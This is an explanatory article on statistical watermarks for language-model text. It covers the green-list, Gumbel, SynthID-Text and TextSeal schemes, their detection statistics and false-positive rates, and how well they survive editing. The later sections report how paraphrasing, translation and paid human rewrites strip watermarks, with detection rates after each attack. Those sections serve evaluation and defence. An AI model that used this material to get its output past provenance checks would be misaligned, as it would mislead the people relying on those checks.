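# Detection rates and robustness of watermarks for language model text

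## How the watermarks work and what their statistics promise

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a detector can test for it with a secret key, the number that determines the pattern. Teachers would like such a test for essays, and AI developers would like one to keep machine text out of their training data. Other detectors are trained to recognize typical features of machine prose, and nobody can say beforehand how often they will mistake human writing for machine text. With a watermark, one can calculate this error rate, at least in principle, because the pattern depends on a key that the human writer does not have.

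The idea became public in November 2022, when Scott Aaronson described a working prototype at OpenAI in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A University of Maryland group published the green-list watermark in 2023, and Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024. Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces that watermark back through SynthID-Text to his own scheme.

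### From probabilities to a keyed choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today is cold and", the draw might produce "grey" 50% of the time and "overcast" 30% of the time.

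Computers usually make such draws with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. A watermark computes the seed by applying a hash function to the secret key and the last few tokens of the text. A hash function scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. To someone without the key, the draws look like ordinary randomness. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. For each token, it recomputes the seed from the key and the preceding tokens, then checks how much that seed would have favoured the token.

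Schemes differ in how many preceding tokens they use to compute the seed. Aaronson's prototype used runs of five tokens, with the first four determining the seed, while the simplest green-list scheme uses one. When the window is very short, the same contexts recur and the watermark biases the text the same way each time, but with a longer window, changing one word spoils the seeds of more tokens.

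### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, begin with a strict version of the watermark. A hash of the previous token randomly splits the vocabulary into green and red halves, and the model may write only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know which tokens are green would write T green tokens in a row with probability 1/2^T. But if "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model cannot write it.

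The practical version adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary. Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. With that δ, γ = 0.25 and a great many equally likely tokens to choose from, the share of green tokens rises from 25% to 71%. But if a red token starts with 99% of the probability, the model still picks it about 97% of the time.

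The detector counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text and computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would give on average:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

One sample in the paper has 36 tokens, with γ = 0.25. Unmarked text of that length would contain 36 × 0.25 = 9 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √6.75, or 2.6. The sample contains 28, so z = 19/2.6 = 7.3 (the paper gives 7.4). Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is the probability that unmarked text would score at least this high.

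That p-value comes from the normal approximation, which is inaccurate this far into the tail for so short a text. Under the exact binomial distribution, the chance of 28 or more green tokens is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, several hundred times larger. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion about this sample, but it can change the result in borderline cases. For that reason, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) recommend the exact distribution in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*.

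Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a minimum for the expected number of green tokens in marked text. This minimum rises with the entropy of the text, which is high when many tokens would fit next and near zero when only one would. For 200-token texts from a small model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the minimum was 142 green tokens, and the texts averaged 159.5.

### The Gumbel watermark

Aaronson's Gumbel scheme, named after an equivalent formula that uses Gumbel noise, leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and replaces the random draw. Aaronson explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that a keyed function gives every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. The exponent lowers the results of unlikely tokens the most. Suppose one token has p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, so its result is 0.5^(1/0.9) =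 0.46. A second token with p = 0.1 has the result r^10, so the software picks it over the first only if its r exceeds 0.93.

Averaged over all possible values of the r's, each token wins with exactly its own probability p. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on a successor to the scheme, gives the proof. The quantity −ln r behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing it by p gives the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) has the event that comes first, and each event's probability of coming first is proportional to its rate.

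To test a text, the detector looks up each token's r and sums the values of −ln(1−r). In unmarked text, r is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

The average is higher in watermarked text. When two tokens are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the larger r, so its score is the larger of the two and averages 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With k equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, the harmonic number H(k). When the probabilities are unequal, the score of a chosen token with probability p averages H(1/p), with the harmonic numbers extended to fractions. Sander and colleagues get the same result by integration. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the chosen token's r. For two equally likely tokens, its density is 2r, and −ln(1−r) again averages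 1.5.

Each token's score in unmarked text has a standard deviation of 1, so n tokens with an average score of μ give z = √n(μ − 1).

| Choice at each token | Average score | Tokens for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced (one token possible) | 1 | no length suffices |
| 90% against 10% | 1.26 | about 246 |
| Even, two tokens | 1.5 | 64 |
| Even, four tokens | 2.08 | about 14 |

Practical use requires somewhat longer texts than these, for two reasons. First, when the average z is 4, about half of the watermarked texts score below 4. Catching about 98% of them at that threshold takes about 156 even two-way choices instead of 64. Second, the normal curve is inaccurate here, as it was for the green list. It gives an unmarked text a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching z = 4, while the exact gamma distribution gives about 2 in 10,000 for a text of 64 tokens.

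### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark that chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens determine a string of bits for every candidate, one bit for each round, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The entrants are drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. In the first round, the entrants meet in pairs and the token with the higher first bit goes through, with ties broken at random. The second round uses the second bit, and so on until one token is left.

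Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, has a small example for the sentence about the weather. The candidates are "grey" (50%, bits 1-0-1), "overcast" (30%, bits 0-1-0), "gloomy" (15%, bits 0-0-1) and "cloudy" (5%, bits 1-0-0). Eight entrants play three rounds:

- Round one: "cloudy" and "grey" tie at 1 and "cloudy" wins the toss; "grey" beats "overcast"; "overcast" and "gloomy" tie at 0 and "overcast" wins the toss; "grey" meets "grey".
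- Round two: "grey" and "cloudy" tie at 0 and "grey" wins the toss; "overcast" beats the other "grey", 1 to 0.
- Round three: "grey" beats "overcast", 1 to 0, and becomes the next word.

The paper's experiments mostly use 30 rounds, which would require about a billion entrants per token, but a formula makes them unnecessary. According to *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), one round changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − q), where g is the token's bit and q is the combined probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. In the first round of the example, q = 0.55 and the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 72.5%. After all three rounds, it reaches 82%. Different preceding words would have given "grey" different bits and might have lowered its probability.

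The simplest score for a text is the average bit over all tokens and all rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and the bits for "grey" in the example average two thirds. In a single round, the chosen token's bit averages ½ + ¼(1 − C), where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token. That average is close to 0.75 when very many tokens are equally likely, 0.625 when there are two equally likely tokens and 0.5 when only one token is possible.

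Each round also narrows the choice for the next. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem from the SynthID-Text supplement that C rises on average with every round, unless only one token was possible from the start. For choices between two equally likely tokens, the average bit is 0.625 in the first round, 0.609 in the second and 0.597 in the third. Reaching an average z of 4 takes 256 such choices with one round, 146 with two and 109 with three, so later rounds help less. A plain average over many rounds dilutes the strong evidence from early rounds with weak evidence from later ones. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how SynthID-Text addresses this with a weighted average that gives early rounds more weight.

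Dathathri and colleagues also offer a Bayesian score, which learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. It detects more marked text, and they use it for most of their experiments. Sander and colleagues object that a learned score has no calculable rate of false alarms, and they report that it got much worse on kinds of text outside its training examples. They are promoting a rival scheme, and they could not reproduce the original detector's performance. Still, their first objection is statistically correct, because a threshold for a learned score is only as good as the sample of human text used to set it.

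### What "non-distortionary" means

A watermark is non-distortionary if it leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys. The Gumbel watermark is non-distortionary by the waiting-time argument. SynthID-Text is non-distortionary when two tokens compete in each match, because g and q both average one half, so the factor 1 + g − q averages 1.

With three or more competitors per match, the watermark no longer preserves the model's token probabilities on average. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% and there is a single round, the likelier token keeps its 90% on average with two competitors but drops to 88.2% with three. The average bit of the chosen token rises from 0.545 to 0.5675, so the signal, measured as the excess over 0.5, grows by half. Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary configuration and intend it for cases where detection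 matters more than quality.

The green-list watermark is also distortionary, because it changes token probabilities even when averaged over keys. If exactly one of the same two tokens is green and δ = 2, the likely token comes out 98.5% of the time when it is green and 55% when it is red, which averages 77% instead of the original 90%. This contradicts a 2023 claim by Fernandez and colleagues that the scheme is unbiased on average over keys. *TextSeal*, with Fernandez among its authors, classes it as distortionary.

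A watermark can satisfy this single-token definition and still produce odd text. When the same few tokens recur within an answer, the seed recurs too, and a Gumbel watermark may pick the same continuation again and fall into a loop. Dathathri and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, which requires every whole answer to keep its original probability on average over keys. They achieve it by switching the watermark off wherever a context has already occurred in the answer, which loses some of the signal.

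With a Gumbel watermark and a fixed key, a model gives the same answer every time to the same prompt. *TextSeal* restores variety by switching at random between two keys. If it uses both keys equally often, the z-score falls by a factor of √2, so the detector needs twice as much text for the same confidence.

### Length and entropy

In all three schemes, each watermarked token adds a little to the score on average, so the expected excess over unmarked text grows in proportion to length. Chance fluctuations partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. The z-score is the ratio of the excess to this standard deviation, so it also grows with the square root of length, and a text four times as long has twice the expected z-score.

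Text without entropy gives the watermark no excess score to accumulate. Aaronson's example on AXRP was a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the model has nothing to choose except perhaps the spacing. Forced tokens also weaken detection in mixed text because they add noise. Sixty-four even choices give the Gumbel watermark an average z of 4, but mixing them with 64 forced tokens lowers z to 2.8. Getting back to 4 takes 256 tokens, half of them forced. Halving the average entropy therefore quadruples the length needed. This matches a theorem Aaronson states, in which the number of tokens needed grows with 1/(entropy)² and with log(1/α), where α is the accepted probability of error. Reducing α requires less additional text, since going from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 only doubles the length.

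*TextSeal* recovers part of the loss by giving more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible choices. For this weighting, the detector needs a second language model to estimate the entropy at each position.

Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can make it even more so. Assuming an even choice at every token is therefore optimistic for a strong model, and the text length calculated as enough for detection with an older model may be too short for a newer one.

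### Error rates

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that it flags. Lowering the score required to flag a text raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. If a detector flags every text with a p-value below 0.01, its FPR should be 1%. If it flags texts with z-scores above 4, its FPR should be about 3 in 100,000 under the normal approximation.

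The guarantee on the false-positive rate does not depend on the author's style or on which model is in use. It does assume that the text is independent of the key and that each token is an independent trial, and repetitive text breaks the second assumption. The true-positive rate has no such general guarantee because it depends on the entropy of the text.

Many papers instead report a single figure, the AUC, which is the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most watermarked texts when the false-positive rate must be low. Suppose that watermarked texts have an average z of 2, with the same bell-shaped spread as unmarked texts have around 0. The AUC is then 0.92, but a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of z = 2.33, which only 37% of the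 watermarked texts reach. With a threshold of z = 4, the detector finds 2% of them.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, far more than 1% of accusations can be wrong. If a school runs this detector at the 1% threshold on 1,000 essays, 50 of them watermarked, it will flag about 19 of the 50 and 9 or 10 of the other 950. About a third of the students whose essays are flagged will have done nothing wrong.

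## Detection of unedited text: false positives and the length needed

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the first detection rates for the green-list watermark in 2023. They took news articles from the web, cut off the end of each, and had OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, write a continuation of about 200 tokens. They generated about 500 texts for each watermark setting.

| Bias δ | Green fraction γ | TPR at z = 4 | TPR at z = 5 |
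|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

With δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the detector missed 1.6% of the texts. It would have missed fewer than one in a million if every text had average entropy. All the missed texts were in the lowest quarter of the entropy range. One of them, which scored z = −1.1, was a published sports report that the model had reproduced almost word for word, apparently from memory. Another, which scored z = 2.4, was an ice hockey report full of times and time zones, which left the model little choice of words.

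The detector flagged none of the human texts in these runs, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000 at z = 4. If the true false-positive rate were 0.6%, a run of 500 texts would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). A run with none therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.6%, 200 times the theoretical rate. Confirming 3 in 100,000 in the same way would take about 100,000 texts.

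### Why the formula can fail

Repetitive text violates the formula's assumption that tokens are independent, because the hash gives the same result each time the same words recur. Suppose a human-written list of 200 tokens has a bullet after a line break 40 times, and the detector tests for a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5. For half of all possible keys, a bullet after a line break is green, so all 40 bullets count as green. The other 160 tokens add 80 green tokens on average, which brings the average total to 120 instead of the expected 100 and the average z to 2.8. About 9% of these keys give a z above 4. The list therefore has a 4% to 5% chance of a false positive, more than a thousand times what the formula gives.

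Fernandez and colleagues ran the first large test of false positives. They took 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages, cut each to 256 tokens and scored it with ten keys, which gave a million results for each scheme and window length. With z-tests, both the green-list and the Gumbel watermark had false-positive rates far above the theoretical ones. One entry repeated formatting tokens so often that its p-value was 10⁻²¹, far below that of the watermarked sample in the original green-list paper.

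Longer windows brought the measured false-positive rates closer to the theoretical ones, but reliable p-values would have required windows of well over eight tokens, and windows that long make a watermark easy to damage by editing. Switching from the normal approximation to the exact distributions narrowed the gap, especially at low false-positive rates. Fernandez and colleagues removed most of the remaining gap by counting each sequence, meaning the window plus the token after it, only once per text. Kirchenbauer's group had suggested this but had not measured its effect. With both changes, the measured rates matched the theoretical ones, except that they were slightly higher when the seed did not depend on the preceding tokens.

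Fernandez and colleagues then used the corrected tests, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, to measure how many watermarked answers from Guanaco-7B, an early open chatbot, the detectors would catch. Detection depended strongly on temperature, a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1. With a one-token window and a temperature of 0.8, the detectors caught 41% of answers with the green-list watermark at δ = 2 and 35% with the Gumbel watermark. At a temperature of 1, they caught 66% with the Gumbel watermark.

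The stricter threshold explains little of the drop from 98.4% to 41%. It corresponds to a z of about 4.3, and in the 2023 table even a threshold of 5 lowers the detection rate by less than one percentage point at this setting. More of the drop probably comes from the chatbot's lower entropy, and perhaps from shorter answers.

### One key for everything

Even if the detector counts each sequence once, the false-positive rate for a particular key can differ from the theoretical rate, which is an average over all possible keys. This matters because a company may use a single key for years. *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) illustrates the problem with a deliberately bad watermark. Its key sorts the vocabulary into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, the false-positive rate is 1%, but if the key puts the full stop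 in the first class, the detector flags most human texts.

Real watermarks can have a mild form of this fault. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* gives the example of a key with which ordinary human text is 50.5% green instead of 50%. In a text of 200 tokens, this raises a nominal false-positive rate of 1% to only 1.4%. But the excess accumulates with length, as a real watermark's signal does, and the rate reaches 9% at 10,000 tokens and 80% at 100,000. To avoid this, the researchers tested 50 keys for each setup on unmarked texts and kept the one that performed best. They then checked the chosen keys' false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

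Gloaguen and colleagues tested for this fault by drawing 1,000 keys and scoring 20,000 unmarked texts with each, half of them chatbot replies and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages. A scheme failed if clearly more than 5% of its keys produced too many false positives. Their versions of the Gumbel watermark and SynthID-Text failed, while TextSeal passed. The excess of false positives was probably small. In the same project, AI agents designed 52 watermark variants, and for all but one of these, multiplying the p-values by at most 1.08 was enough to pass. The test only went down to a threshold of 1 in 1,000, so it does not show how these schemes behave at 1 in 100,000.

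The measured false-positive rate also depends on which unmarked texts are tested. One agent's early design combined a watermark with a classifier trained to recognize machine-written prose, and the agent set the thresholds on human texts for a total false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier then flagged 31% of unmarked chatbot replies because it had learned the general features of AI text, which a watermark detector should ignore.

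### Which scheme detects best

Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with the Gumbel watermark on three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate than the Gumbel watermark at the same text length. The difference was larger at low temperatures, where there is little entropy for a watermark to use. Part of the difference may come from SynthID-Text's learned Bayesian score rather than the tournament.

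In 200-token texts from Gemma 7B, tested at different watermark strengths, the distortionary version of SynthID-Text allowed substantially more texts to be detected than the green list did for the same loss of quality, measured by how predictable the text was to a language model. SynthID-Text also has a detector that gives no verdict when the score is ambiguous, which lowers the error rates on the remaining texts.

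*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, from Meta, reports better results for the Gumbel watermark than for SynthID-Text. In these tests, a model rewrote existing text and watermarked the new version. The Gumbel watermark offered the best combination of fluency and detectability when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote 200-token passages from Dickens by ordinary random sampling. It also performed best on computer code. Google's researchers, by contrast, found that their own scheme, SynthID-Text, did better. Meta's researchers later built TextSeal on the Gumbel watermark. The two groups used different tasks, models and detectors, so both results may be correct.

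Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich developed neither scheme. They took 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts from real chatbot conversations and had two models write answers of 200 to 300 tokens at a temperature of 1. The table gives the percentage of answers with a p-value below 0.01, for the worst of five keys. ConcordMark and RotationFirst are two of the watermarks that AI agents designed.

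| Scheme | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | Qwen3.8-27B, English | Qwen3.8-27B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 93 | 89 | 95 | 84 |
| SynthID-Text | 95 | 90 | 97 | 88 |
| TextSeal | 95 | 91 | 97 | 88 |
| ConcordMark, simple detector | 94 | 89 | 96 | 85 |
| ConcordMark, detector using a language model | 96 | 91 | 98 | 90 |
| RotationFirst | 91 | 89 | 86 | 81 |

With 1,000 texts per language, chance can move these figures by a percentage point or two, so SynthID-Text and TextSeal performed about equally well. For unedited text at a 1% threshold, this test does not support Sander and colleagues' claim that TextSeal "strictly dominates" SynthID-Text in detection strength. The Gumbel watermark did slightly worse, perhaps partly because the ETH group scored it with a different statistic from Aaronson's sum. The group also tested thresholds from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million,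 and ConcordMark with the more compute-intensive detector gave the strongest detection overall.

Language affected detection more than the choice between the established schemes did. SynthID-Text's detection rate was 5 to 9 percentage points lower for Chinese answers than for English ones, although Dathathri and colleagues had reported consistent performance across languages.

The 2023 figures also look optimistic beside these results. The Gumbel watermark, SynthID-Text and TextSeal missed 3% to 7% of the English answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. In 2023, the green list with δ = 2 missed only 1.6% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate over 300 times lower. However, it distorts the model's probabilities, which makes the watermark easier to detect, and it was tested on a small model that had not been trained as a chatbot.

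### How much text is enough

Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed that their watermark could be detected from "as few as 25 tokens". This is possible if the model has very many equally good choices at every step, since 25 tokens would then give an average z of 5.3 with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Their own news texts had less entropy. With γ = 0.5, about 80% of the tokens were green, and at that rate half of the texts reach a p-value of 1 in 100,000 after about 50 tokens.

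Detecting a watermark in factual text can require many more tokens. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs with a Gumbel watermark and kept only outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. For English, the median p-value was about 1 in 6,500 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.8, the median was 0.015, so a detector with a 1% threshold would have missed more than half of the texts. For French, the median at the lower temperature was 0.15.

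The watermark was almost undetectable in code at a temperature of 1. In a test where models rewrote 1,138 short Python functions, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the detector found 4% of the functions from Llama-3.1-8B and none from the 70-billion-parameter model. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased the smaller model's detection rate to 41%, but the share of its functions that passed their tests fell from 92% to 71%. The detector found 29% of the functions that still worked. For the larger model, it found none at any of the three temperatures tested.

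The z-score grows with the square root of length, so these results give a rough estimate of how long a text must be for the detector to have an even chance of finding it:

| Text and watermark | Tokens at 1% FPR | Tokens at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| News by OPT-1.3B, green list (δ = 2, γ = 0.5) | under 20 | about 50 |
| Wikipedia rewritten by Llama-3.1-8B, Gumbel, temperature 1 | about 200 | about 700 |
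| The same at temperature 0.8 | about 600 | about 1,900 |
| Python rewritten by Llama-3.1-8B, Gumbel, temperature 1 | 600–900 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Python rewritten by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Gumbel, temperature 1 | over 10,000 | tens of thousands |

To detect 95% of watermarked texts instead of half, the detector would need about three times as many tokens at a false positive rate of 1%, and about twice as many at a rate of 1 in 100,000, even if all the texts had the same entropy.

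The estimates for rewritten text are probably too pessimistic for ordinary chatbot answers, because a model answering a question can choose what to mention, while one rewriting a paragraph must keep its facts and names. In the ETH test, 200 to 300 tokens were enough to detect well over 90% of the English answers at a 1% false positive rate, and SynthID-Text needed no more text than the Gumbel watermark. The established schemes had slightly higher detection rates on English answers from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model than on those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a larger model does not always carry a weaker watermark. But for short functions and close rewrites, a minimum of 25 tokens is too low by a factor of ten or more.

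### What the rates mean for 10,000 essays

Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays, all written by people, with one key and one test per essay. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 100 of them. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it flags an average of one essay in every ten such batches. Detecting 95% of watermarked essays takes about 2.2 times as much text at the stricter threshold, which seems worthwhile when a false positive can lead to a disciplinary hearing. Running the test again on a flagged essay doesn't help, because the same text and key always give the same score.

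Running more tests on each essay quickly raises the false positive rate. If the software cuts each essay into ten passages and flags the essay when any passage has a p-value below 0.01, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and about 960 students are falsely flagged. If it also tries five keys, because several companies watermark their models or one company has changed its key, the 50 tests per essay raise the chance to 39.5%, or about 3,950 essays. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for each test, the same 50 tests would flag about five. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Overlapping passages also raise the rate, but by less.

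The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests and an overall rate of 1%, each p-value must be below 0.0002. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend this correction for a model that switches at random between several keys to make the pattern harder for outsiders to work out. The stricter threshold alone requires about 70% more text for the same detection rate. Splitting the essay weakens detection more, because a passage one tenth as long has an expected z-score only about a third as high. Testing passages separately is therefore a poor way to examine an essay that a model wrote from start to finish, but it can find one long watermarked passage in an otherwise human essay that a test of the whole text might miss.

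## Detection after editing, paraphrasing and translation

Changing a word can weaken a watermark in two ways, because the word carries some of the signal and also helps set the seed for the words after it. With the strict green list, every token is green. If γ = 0.5 and the window is one token, changing one token can turn at most that token and the next one red. Changing 200 of 1,000 tokens in the worst possible way therefore leaves 600 green tokens, while unmarked text would have about 500. That gives z = 100/15.8 = 6.3, still well above a threshold of 4.

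An editor needs the key to do this much damage. Without it, half of the 400 affected tokens are green by chance, so about 800 green tokens remain and z is 19. These figures are for the strict rule, which is the best case for detection. The practical green list starts with a weaker signal, and other schemes have longer windows, so each edit affects more tokens.

Suppose an editor replaces a fraction ρ of the tokens at random. A token keeps its signal only if the editor changes neither the token nor any of the h tokens in its window, which has probability (1 − ρ)^(h+1). The expected z-score shrinks by the same factor. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for its own watermark, which links each token to a nearby one. If the editor replaces 20% of the tokens, a green list with a one-token window keeps 64% of its z-score, and SynthID-Text, with a four-token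 window, keeps 33%. To make up for the loss, the text would have to be 2.4 times as long for the green list and 9.3 times as long for SynthID-Text.

Arabi and colleagues also tried versions of their scheme that link each token to several others. After deleting 30% of the words, they detected 92% of texts with one linked token but 12% with four, although they had only 24 texts per setting. Edits in one place weaken a watermark much less than scattered ones. Rewriting a single block of 40 tokens in a 200-token text breaks only 44 of SynthID-Text's windows, so 78% of the signal survives.

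Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, express the loss as a length. Suppose that an edited text is still greener than chance by a fraction ε, so that its share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε). The excess is then γεT tokens. Putting this excess into the z-score formula and solving for T gives the length at which the average z-score reaches a chosen threshold:

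T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, the required length is 48/ε² tokens. This is 48 tokens if half of them are green (ε = 1) and 1,200 if only 30% are (ε = 0.2). In the second case, only about half of the texts reach the threshold at 1,200 tokens, and catching 95% of them takes about 2,400. Most essays and emails are shorter than that, so a watermark that survives editing can still be too weak to detect reliably in practice.

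Pasting a watermarked passage into a human-written document also lowers the z-score. If m of the document's T tokens are watermarked, the z-score of the whole document is √(m/T) times that of the passage. For example, a passage with z = 8 gives z = 4 in a document four times its length.

### The 2023 tests

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the green-list watermark on continuations of web text by LLaMA-7B, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. At 200 tokens, the AUC for unedited text was above 0.999. They then had the texts rewritten by GPT-3.5 and by Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing. This lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts that started with 600. GPT-3.5 in effect summarized the longer texts, cutting them to about 300 tokens, so the detector also had less text to score.

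Watermarked passages were harder to detect inside human-written documents. When a quarter of the tokens were watermarked, the AUC was below 0.7 for documents of 200 tokens and below 0.85 for documents of 600. The paper's introduction gives "above 0.95" for 150 watermarked tokens in 600, perhaps with a different detector. When only a tenth of the text was watermarked, a detector that searches for the stretch with the highest z-score did much better than a test of the whole document.

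People removed more of the watermark than either model did. The researchers paid 14 graduate students to rewrite answers by the chatbot Vicuna, with $100 gift certificates for the best rewrites. The students were asked to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens to recognize the rewritten text at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, such text is about 32% green, against 25% for unmarked text. The detector would miss about half of the rewrites at 800 tokens, but it would catch nearly 90% at 1,000 words, or roughly 1,300 tokens, if all the students left the same amount of the watermark.

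Most of the study's headline results are AUCs, which make the watermark look more robust than it would be at a usable threshold. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.905 for SynthID-Text after a light paraphrase, but the detector found only 5.8% of the texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies usually give detection rates at a stated false-positive rate:

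- Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, tested SynthID-Text on a small Llama model.
- Li and colleagues compared several older schemes with AliMark, their own watermark, which works on whole sentences.
- Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, tested a watermark based on the meanings of tokens, at two strengths.
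- Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, had models paraphrase green-list texts up to eight times in a row.
- Arabi and colleagues designed TANGO for diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text in no fixed order. They compared it with a fixed green list, which favours the same tokens at every position.

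| Study | Scheme | Model and length | Edit | FPR | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 200 tokens | Light paraphrase (Dipper) | 23% | 100% | 89.5% |
| | SynthID-Text | same | Into Chinese and back | 22.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Green list | OPT-1.3B, 12 sentences | Paraphrase sentence by sentence | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
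| | SynthID-Text | same | same | 1% | 100% | 5.8% |
| | AliMark | same | same | 1% | 100% | 93.8% |
| | Green list | same | Full rewrite (GPT-3.5) | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| | SynthID-Text | same | same | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| | AliMark | same | same | 1% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Green list | Llama-3.2-3B, 200 tokens | Paraphrase (GPT-4o-mini) | 1% | 99.9% | 19.9% |
| | SynthID-Text | same | same | 1% | 99.9% | 42.3% |
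| | Dual-embedding, weaker | same | same | 1% | 98.6% | 35.2% |
| | Dual-embedding, stronger | same | same | 1% | 99.9% | 54.3% |
| | Green list | same | Into German | 1% | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| | SynthID-Text | same | same | 1% | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| | Dual-embedding, stronger | same | same | 1% | 99.9% | 52.1% |
| Arabi and colleagues | TANGO | Dream-7B, 128 tokens | Deleting 30% of words | 1% | 100% | 73% |
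| | Fixed green list | same | same | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Mansouri and colleagues | Green list, usual z-test | Llama-3-8B, up to 1,500 tokens | One paraphrase | 1% | – | 42% |
| | Green list, usual z-test | same | Eight paraphrases | 1% | – | 24% |
| | Green list, trained detector | same | One paraphrase | 1% | – | 84% |
| | Green list, trained detector | same | Eight paraphrases | 1% | – | 64% |

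At a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors identified between 0% and 20% of green-list texts of a few hundred tokens after a single machine paraphrase, and between 0% and 42% of SynthID-Text ones. After translation into German, they identified 2% to 3% of each. Every group in the table was also promoting its own scheme or detector, and Li and colleagues ran the rival schemes at their default settings, so the comparisons between schemes probably favour the new ones.

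Arabi and colleagues also tested translation into another language and back. This lowered TANGO's detection rate more than the fixed green list's, because translation reorders clauses and so separates the linked tokens.

### Why the results differ so much

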